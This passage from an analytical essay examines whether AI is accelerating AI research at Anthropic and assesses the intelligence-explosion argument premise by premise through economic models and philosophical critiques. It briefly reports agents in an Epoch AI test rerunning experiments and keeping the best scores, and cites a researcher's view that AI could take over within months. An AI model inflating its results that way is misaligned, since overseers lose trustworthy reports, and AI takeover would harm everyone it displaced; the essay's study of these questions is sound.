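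The formula also helps to interpret Anthropic's index. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If that share fairly measures the old working time, most of a doubling has to come from AI's help with work that people still lead, as the staff told METR it did.

Naam's finding that agents reliably finish only short tasks on their own is consistent with a doubling. But if the remaining 45% consists of long tasks and choices of direction, speeding it up may require reliability and judgment that agents still lack.

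Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but they usually don't. When coding takes less time, a researcher who used to plan one experiment carefully may try ten quick versions instead. If this also saves planning time, the part of the work that looked fixed has shrunk. But if each version needs a large training run, the researcher ends up waiting for computers instead of code.

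### When researchers have to wait for computers

Economists handle this with a production function, a formula for how much output a mixture of inputs yields. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple one to work backwards from METR's result. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She concludes that if AI has doubled Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two.

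Cotra first separates two sources of progress. Companies use more training compute, and researchers find methods that get more from the same compute. Training compute has kept growing at about its old rate, so all of the acceleration must come from better methods. If the two sources used to contribute equally, methods must now improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra settles on a range of two to three times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

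The second step allows for the fact that researchers need computers to test their ideas. Suppose that labour L and experiment compute C matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

research speed = L^½ × C^½

With compute fixed, doubling the speed of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra adds to this because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and arrives at a gain of perhaps ten times for each researcher. She means that each researcher does ten days of work every day, which is worth far more than having ten assistants to manage.

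Cotra's estimate of ten is close to the twelve in the staff polls, and she finds the match surprisingly good. It is less impressive given that she also considers substantially more or less than ten plausible, so a poll result of six or twenty would probably have seemed to fit as well.

Her account and Amdahl's both turn a gain of about twelve into a doubling, but they differ on what happens next. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, more labour always helps, though less each time, because researchers can use it to get more out of each experiment. Amdahl's law sets a ceiling because nothing can replace the slow part. At the other extreme, labour and compute might work only in fixed proportions, so extra labour would do nothing once the computers are fully busy. The table compares the three, with compute fixed and the two inputs equally important at the start.

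| Growth in research labour | Cobb-Douglas | Amdahl's law | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 12 times | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 times | 10 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 2 | 1 |

The column closest to the truth probably depends on the kind of research. Labour can replace a lot of compute when compute is being wasted. A researcher with plenty of help can catch bugs before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early, test an idea on a small model first, and rewrite slow code so that the same chips can run more experiments. Optimising the software that runs finished models needs little compute.

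Research labour is a poor substitute for compute when an effect appears only at full scale. If a method helps a small model but harms a large one, studying the small model won't reliably reveal the harm, so researchers have to train the large one to find out. Training time can also limit progress, even with unlimited money. If a new model takes nine months of research and then three months of training, making the research 12 times faster cuts the total from 12 months to 3.75, and instant research would only cut it to three.

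METR found no sign that data, ideas or compute for training and experiments would stop progress from continuing or accelerating over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its picture of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Bottlenecks could still reduce the speed-up without stopping progress. If the staff really are twelve times as productive, something already keeps the company from going twelve times as fast.

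### Can the loop keep itself going?

A doubling leads to an explosion only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner. In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson stated this condition in terms of r, the number of times that AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research and faces no other limit, progress accelerates when r is above one.

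To see why, suppose that AI has taken over the research and that the next doubling of total effort takes 12 months. The doubling after that requires twice as much new effort, but AI software has become 2^r times better, so the work goes 2^r times faster. It therefore takes 12 × 2/2^r months. If r is 1.5, successive doublings take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If r is 0.7, they take 12, 14.8 and 18.2 months, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the research. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes 12 months.

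Eth and Davidson thought that r might well be above one. But the condition is harder to meet when research also needs something that AI can't multiply. If research speed rises only with the square root of AI labour, as in Cotra's function, r has to be above two. While people still do essential parts of the work, better AI raises research speed even less, so r would have to be higher still.

Cunningham and colleagues measured such loops in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) and found them not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Two months later METR reported that progress at Anthropic had doubled. A simple calculation shows that the two findings are compatible.

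Let s be the strength of the loop, meaning that a 1% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring a further improvement of s%. That brings another of s × s%, and so on. If s is below one, the sum settles down, and progress driven by outside inputs such as new staff and new computers ends up faster by a factor of

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1 / (1 − s)

A loop with a strength of 0.5 doubles the rate of progress, which then stays at that level. The table applies the formula to the speed-ups that METR considers possible, as if AI had caused all of the acceleration and the pace had already settled.

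| Speed-up | Implied strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.23 |
| 1.7 times | 0.4 |
| 2 times | 0.5 |
| 3 times | 0.67 |

All of these are below one, so even a tripling would not show that the loop can sustain itself. But if METR's finding is right, the loop is already strong enough to matter, which should raise most people's estimates of how strong it might get. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of at most 1.3 this year, said that he had been seriously wrong and called the report a big update towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within one to two years.

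The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the pace has settled. If the loop's strength were above one, the pace would also double on its way to higher levels, so we can't distinguish the two cases from a single estimate of the current pace. METR reports signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, which would fit a loop that is still getting stronger. It also sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

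Cotra thinks compounding is a reasonable default expectation, and calculates that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reads the report similarly. He thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear. His post *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other people's reactions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, while Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. The post also has a section on the many people who remain sceptical.

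On Cotra's own account, the rise in the staff polls from 6 to 12 need not be evidence of compounding. As researchers use up the easy ideas, they need more and more help to keep progress at its new rate, so help from AI could double every few months while progress stays at twice the old pace.

A further rise in the rate of progress while training compute follows its old trend would be better evidence. By the formula, raising the strength of the loop from 0.5 to 0.75 would take progress from twice to four times the old rate, and raising it to 0.9 would take it to ten times. So a loop well short of self-sustaining could still shorten a forecast by years. If index scores for Anthropic's next few models rise at three or four times the old rate, the loop is getting stronger. If scores keep rising at about twice the old rate for another year while Claude leads far more than 26% of the research,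 then the work that AI has not sped up, or the wait for computers, is probably holding progress back.

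## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

The argument that a loop of AI improving AI ends in an explosion goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (variously dated 1965 or 1966), long before any AI system could take part in such a loop. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity "could design even better machines", and that there "would then unquestionably be" an explosion.

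The step from "could" to "would" goes from a capability to an achievement, and Good's sentence contains no reason for thinking that the one leads to the other. Written out in full for AI research, the argument needs four premises:

1. AI will be able to do AI research.
2. AI that is able to do AI research will get results.
3. Those results will make AI more capable, in proportion to the capability that produced them.
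4. The cycle will repeat, and it will speed up.

### Capacities and defeaters

The philosopher David Chalmers noticed that the second premise was missing. In *The Singularity* (2010), he says that we should expect ever more intelligent machines "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of". His own version of the argument goes from human-level AI to AI beyond the most intelligent human, and then to AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He qualifies every step with "absent defeaters".

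A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into motivational ones, such as disinclination and deliberate prevention (for example by law), and situational ones, such as disasters and shortages of resources.

Without defeaters, the second premise is true by definition, because Chalmers defines a capacity as something a system will exercise if it is sufficiently motivated and its circumstances are reasonably favourable. But this definition makes the first premise harder to satisfy, because unreliability counts against having a capacity. Suppose an agent has money, computers and clear instructions, and still gets only one paper in ten past expert reviewers. Nothing is preventing it from exercising a capacity to write good papers, so by Chalmers's definition it lacks that capacity, or has only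 the lesser capacity to write a good paper occasionally. Chalmers admits that the line between lacking a capacity and being prevented from exercising it is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could count as either.

Most motivational defeaters matter less when a company runs the system on purpose. A talented person may prefer gardening to physics, but a company can restart an agent whenever it stops. The company or its government may still decide to end the research, and Chalmers thought defeaters of this kind were the most likely. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not block such research, because blocking it would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first.

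Designers can also make a system disinclined to build its successors. Anthropic's limits on what Claude Fable 5 can do in advanced AI research are a mild example, though a company can lift such limits for its own staff. The disinclination can also be unintended. Epoch AI wanted a better training method from its test, but some agents reran experiments and kept the best scores, so they were partly working towards a better score instead. Running a thousand copies of those agents would produce many more inflated scores.

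Running many copies of an AI helps with unreliability if someone can pick out the good results. But it makes some shortages worse, because all the copies need the same chips for their experiments. Chalmers observed that most feedback loops in nature slow down or stop for lack of resources such as energy, but he expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI.

### Do gifted people get exceptional results?

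François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, denied the second premise in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing, a culture and tools. In his examples, a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and a smart human raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". He also argued that if brains mattered most, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable, and that they don't. He concluded that our environment, not our brains, limits what we achieve, so a superhuman AI would probably achieve little more than a smart person living today.

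Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known defenders of the explosion argument, answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. His main objection is that humans are too alike to show what a large difference in intelligence would do. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than anyone else's or ten thousand times faster. Even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that would have been a poor reason to think that humans couldn't.

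Yudkowsky also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and became far better than any human. No person could have worked out the game alone and then beaten the masters, who had learned from generations of earlier players. So one machine can sometimes do what no single human could.

Both sides choose examples of gifted people that suit their case. Chalmers defends the third premise partly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a fairly small difference in ability determined whether someone designed a computer or nothing important. But we remember Turing because of what he achieved, and a list of forgotten people with equal ability would give the opposite impression. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, has a better comparison. It notes that researchers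 differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the exceptional ones are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. If so, Chollet is wrong about research at least, although some of that productivity comes from good students, good equipment and an early success that attracted both.

Talent can have a large effect on achievement even if the two are only loosely connected. Suppose researchers' results depend equally on ability, opportunity, choice of problem and hours worked, and that these four vary independently and by the same amount. Ability would then explain a quarter of the variation in results, and many gifted people would have disappointing careers. If ability varied four times as widely, as it might once machines are included, its share would rise to 16/(16 + 3), or 84%, because variance grows with the square of the spread.

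A company can also equalise some of the other factors by giving every copy of a model the same computers and running it day and night. Choosing good problems is harder, whoever does it, and agents have been weakest at research judgment. This part of Chollet's objection still holds, because a company that directs its agents towards unpromising questions will get little from their ability.

The largest difference is that software can be copied. A company with a model that can do an excellent researcher's work can run as many copies as its computers allow. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains a person's influence, and mentions the famous prodigy William James Sidis, whose story he calls rather sad. But he thinks that simulating even average humans, in greater numbers and at higher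 speed, would accelerate science. If he is right, the argument doesn't require machines with exceptional intelligence.

Many copies of a mediocre AI model may not add up to one excellent thinker, just as many mediocre chess players don't add up to a champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who had agreed on their moves in an online forum, led by four strong players. Yudkowsky cites the game as evidence that people combine their thinking inefficiently, partly because speech is so slow. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, whereas different people make different ones. Giving the copies different prompts helps only if the mistake doesn't come from training.

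### If running faster only saves time

Three years before Chollet's essay, Ernest Davis of New York University raised a different objection in a review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that brought the explosion argument to a wide audience. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014) rejects the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had stressed that a comparatively small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over the world. Davis replies that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. A superintelligence might have as much power over us as a human has over a mouse, or only as much as an elephant has.

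Davis adds that running faster only saves time. If one machine is ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* answers that saving time is exactly what Bostrom was worried about. A community of AI scientists that thought a million times faster than people would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 250,000 years in three months. As for the elephant, evolution could not easily have produced the advantages that Bostrom lists, such as much faster hardware and the ability to copy a mind, so we can learn little about them from their absence in nature.

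MIRI also drops the word "intelligence", which Davis thought Bostrom had treated as a single quantity. Chalmers had already shown that the argument can use programming ability alone. His version requires an ability that grows along with the ability to create systems that have it, and a connection between that ability and the ones we care about. If programming ability explodes but scientific ability doesn't follow, the explosion is of very little interest. The worry today is that AI might keep getting better at tasks a program can score while its research judgment lags behind.

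MIRI's argument about speed is stronger than Davis's for forecasting, since forecasts are about time. But Davis's remark also implies that running a machine faster doesn't let it do something it would never do at a slower speed. The TabPFN agent took fourteen hours to reject all its approaches and never reconsidered. A version that ran a million times faster would have taken about a twentieth of a second to reach the same wrong conclusion.

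Much of the thinking in those 250,000 years would also have to happen without new evidence, because three months is about how long a large training run takes. MIRI similarly concedes in a footnote that if a breakthrough requires a huge particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it may matter more than speed of thought.

Yudkowsky's estimates for AI research were far lower. He suggested that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same, progress might go only 50 times faster. If the computers became 1,000 times faster instead, he expected a factor of at most five. In the kind of production function that Cotra used, the first estimate gives an exponent of about 0.57 for research labour (from 1,000^a = 50), close to her one half. So a leading defender of the explosion argument expected progress to speed up much less than thinking, but he thought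 that 50 times the old pace would still be very fast.

### Intelligence without feedback

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, raises a version of Chollet's doubt and says more about where those losses come from. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, a column in The Korea Times from autumn 2026, he argues that intelligence is only as powerful as the feedback it gets. AI has changed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, where data is plentiful and answers can be checked quickly. Curing cancer, however, needs experiments on living systems that take years to respond. People use intelligence first where feedback is best, so intelligence is worth less on the problems that remain.

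Mukunda's main historical example is the atomic bomb. Los Alamos had some of the best physicists in the world, but it accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while 80% went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. This shows that the physicists needed factories, but not that they contributed only 4% of the result, because without the physics nobody would have known what to do with the uranium. AI companies are also already building their equivalent of those plants. Mukunda himself puts this year's planned capital spending by four of the largest technology companies at about $760 billion.

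Research on human expertise supports his point about feedback. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots perform well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts face a new situation each time and may never find out.

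AlphaGo Zero had even better feedback than the forecasters, because the rules of Go determine who wins every game. It is therefore good evidence that a machine can surpass human knowledge where feedback is perfect, but much weaker evidence that a machine can do so in choosing research directions, where it can take years to learn whether a choice was good.

The same paper also describes a way to get better feedback. In a forecasting tournament on world events, the best amateurs beat professional analysts who had access to classified information. They were more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were 100 days ahead. Part of the reason may be that the tournament scored every forecast, which gave participants feedback that analysts rarely get. An AI company that runs thousands of experiments could create similar feedback by having its agents predict each result and training them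 on how the predictions turned out. The paper adds that even if there are hard limits to prediction, humans may be far from them.

AI research is much more like coding than like cancer research, because most experiments on small models give results within hours or days. The main exception is testing whether a method works at full scale. Mukunda's argument is therefore a good reason to expect medicine to move more slowly than AI, but a weaker reason to expect AI research to stall. He cites, without disputing it, a Forethought model that gives a roughly 60% chance that fully automated AI research would compress three years of progress into one.

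### Ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts much more of the argument than Chollet or Davis. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but objects to the step from there to an explosion. He argues that even steady exponential growth is often too slow. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In Bostrom's illustrative model, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs very strong evidence, because rapid growth so often levels off. A well-known model from 1960, for example, predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026.

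He expects AI progress to level off mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first and each later one takes longer to catch. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. In computer chips, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and progress continued at the same rate only because companies spent vastly more on research.

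These examples are weaker evidence about AI than they seem, because drugs don't do drug research, and the chip industry had to hire people to do its extra research. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteen-fold rise in the research needed means that each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. If chips had done all the research themselves, and research speed had doubled each time density did, each doubling would have taken 1.15/2, or 57%, of the time of the previous one. Even if research speed had risen only with the square root of density, the figure would have been 81%. In both cases, progress would have accelerated even though ideas kept getting harder to find.

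*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* relies on a similar reply. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The paper estimates that the number of AI researchers companies could run would grow about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold each year and the computing power available to run it grows 2.5-fold. Within a year, that growth would more than offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity, if productivity fell no faster than it did for chips. It would probably fall faster, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

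A constant loss matters little when research effort grows 25-fold a year. If 97% of what AI researchers did were wasted, about 13 months of this growth would make up for it. But the estimate measures effort by the number of human researchers who would contribute as much, and it assumes that the trends behind it continue until AI matches human researchers. It is disputed whether AI research effort would then turn into results at a steady rate.

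The chip calculation assumes that a chip twice as dense does twice as much research, and Thorstad has a good answer to it. Doubling every two years for fifty years multiplies density by 2^25, or about 33 million. Thorstad asks in what sense machine intelligence could have grown 33 million-fold in that time, if the claim is to be both true and useful to the argument. If doubling hardware or software produces much less than twice as much useful research, the loop is weaker than the chip figures suggest.

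### How much proportion the argument needs

The third premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in his argument, and thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural threat to it. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then a 2.5% gain, and so on. An online *Summary* of Thorstad's paper stresses that even slightly diminishing returns matter a lot when they compound over many cycles.

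The table starts each case with a 10% improvement and varies how large each later gain is compared with the one before.

| Size of each gain, compared with the last | Total improvement in the end | Rounds needed for a 100-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Chalmers's example) | 1.2 times | never |
| 90% | 2.7 times | never |
| 95% | 7 times | never |
| 99% | about 17,000 times | 65 |
| 100% (exact proportion) | no limit | 49 |

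The argument therefore needs something close to exact proportion. At 95%, the process ends with AI seven times better than it started, which would be important but probably isn't what Good had in mind. Nobody can measure research ability well enough to tell 95% from 99%. Yudkowsky, who wrote a long report on the growth rates of what he called cognitive reinvestment, described the question as an open problem.

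The result also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers points out that an argument that works for one measure will fail for another, such as its logarithm. A proportionate gain on a benchmark index could be a large or a small gain in the ability to do research, so we can't use a chart of index scores to determine which row of the table applies.

*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, defends a weaker hypothesis than the one Thorstad attacks. That hypothesis posits a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. This makes the premise easier to satisfy, because a process that stops at seven times could provide such a period. The hypothesis is also less extraordinary, so Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence has less force against it.

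### Will each round be quicker?

The table shows the number of rounds, but the fourth premise is about how long they take. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" in which designers run on the computers they are improving and double the computers' speed with every two years of work they do. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, if physics allowed it.

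Any step with a fixed length, such as a three-month training run, rules out a runaway in the mathematical sense, because no round can be shorter than that step. Progress can still be very fast if each round brings a large gain. If each three-month round improves AI's ability by 10%, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 rounds, or more than twelve years. If each round doubles AI's ability, it takes seven rounds, or 21 months. Some rounds may also be much shorter, because companies can improve a model's tools and its later stages of training without starting a new model.

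METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. As the calculation of the loop's strength showed, this is consistent with a cycle that is speeding up or one that has settled at a higher pace.

### Slow adoption

People often bring in the wider economy at this point. The fullest version of this argument is the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and the work inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at the speed of such changes, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

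This argument is strong when applied to when AI will transform hospitals, courts or factories, but it is much less relevant to the fourth premise. An AI company doesn't need anyone else to adopt its better training methods, so the loop can run with only a few companies using AI, and those companies have more skill and motive than anyone else. People on the other side also expect AI to speed up some fields more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the greatest acceleration in fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less in drug development and particle physics.

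Adoption can still affect AI research through funding. Companies pay for computers with revenue and with investments that future revenue is supposed to repay. Under Cotra's function, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power alone makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year. If customers were slow to find uses for AI and spending on computers stopped growing, the loop would lose that contribution and could continue only if it were strong enough without it.

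### Refuted, weakened or delayed

The gap between ability and results only delays when the first premise becomes true. Agents that can't yet choose good questions or abandon bad ones lack part of the ability to do AI research, but their judgment has been improving along with their coding. Weakening the premise would take evidence of a ceiling, such as several generations of models failing at the same kind of work despite serious attempts to fix the problem.

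The gap between capability and achievement refutes the second premise as Good used it. A system may be able to get a result and still not get it, even with a company behind it and money left to spend. The argument still works with a weaker premise, that capable AI will get enough results to be worth its cost. AI that assists human researchers already seems to meet that standard, but no one has shown that AI working alone would.

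The gap between capability and achievement may grow, which weakens the third premise. If each generation of AI wastes a larger share of its work as the easy, checkable improvements run out, each gain will be a little smaller than the last. The table shows how quickly these small reductions can turn an explosion into a modest improvement.

For the fourth premise, a stable gap only delays the cycle, which can still speed up once it starts. A growing gap could stop it from speeding up. Even without a gap, training runs and other steps of fixed length would limit the pace.
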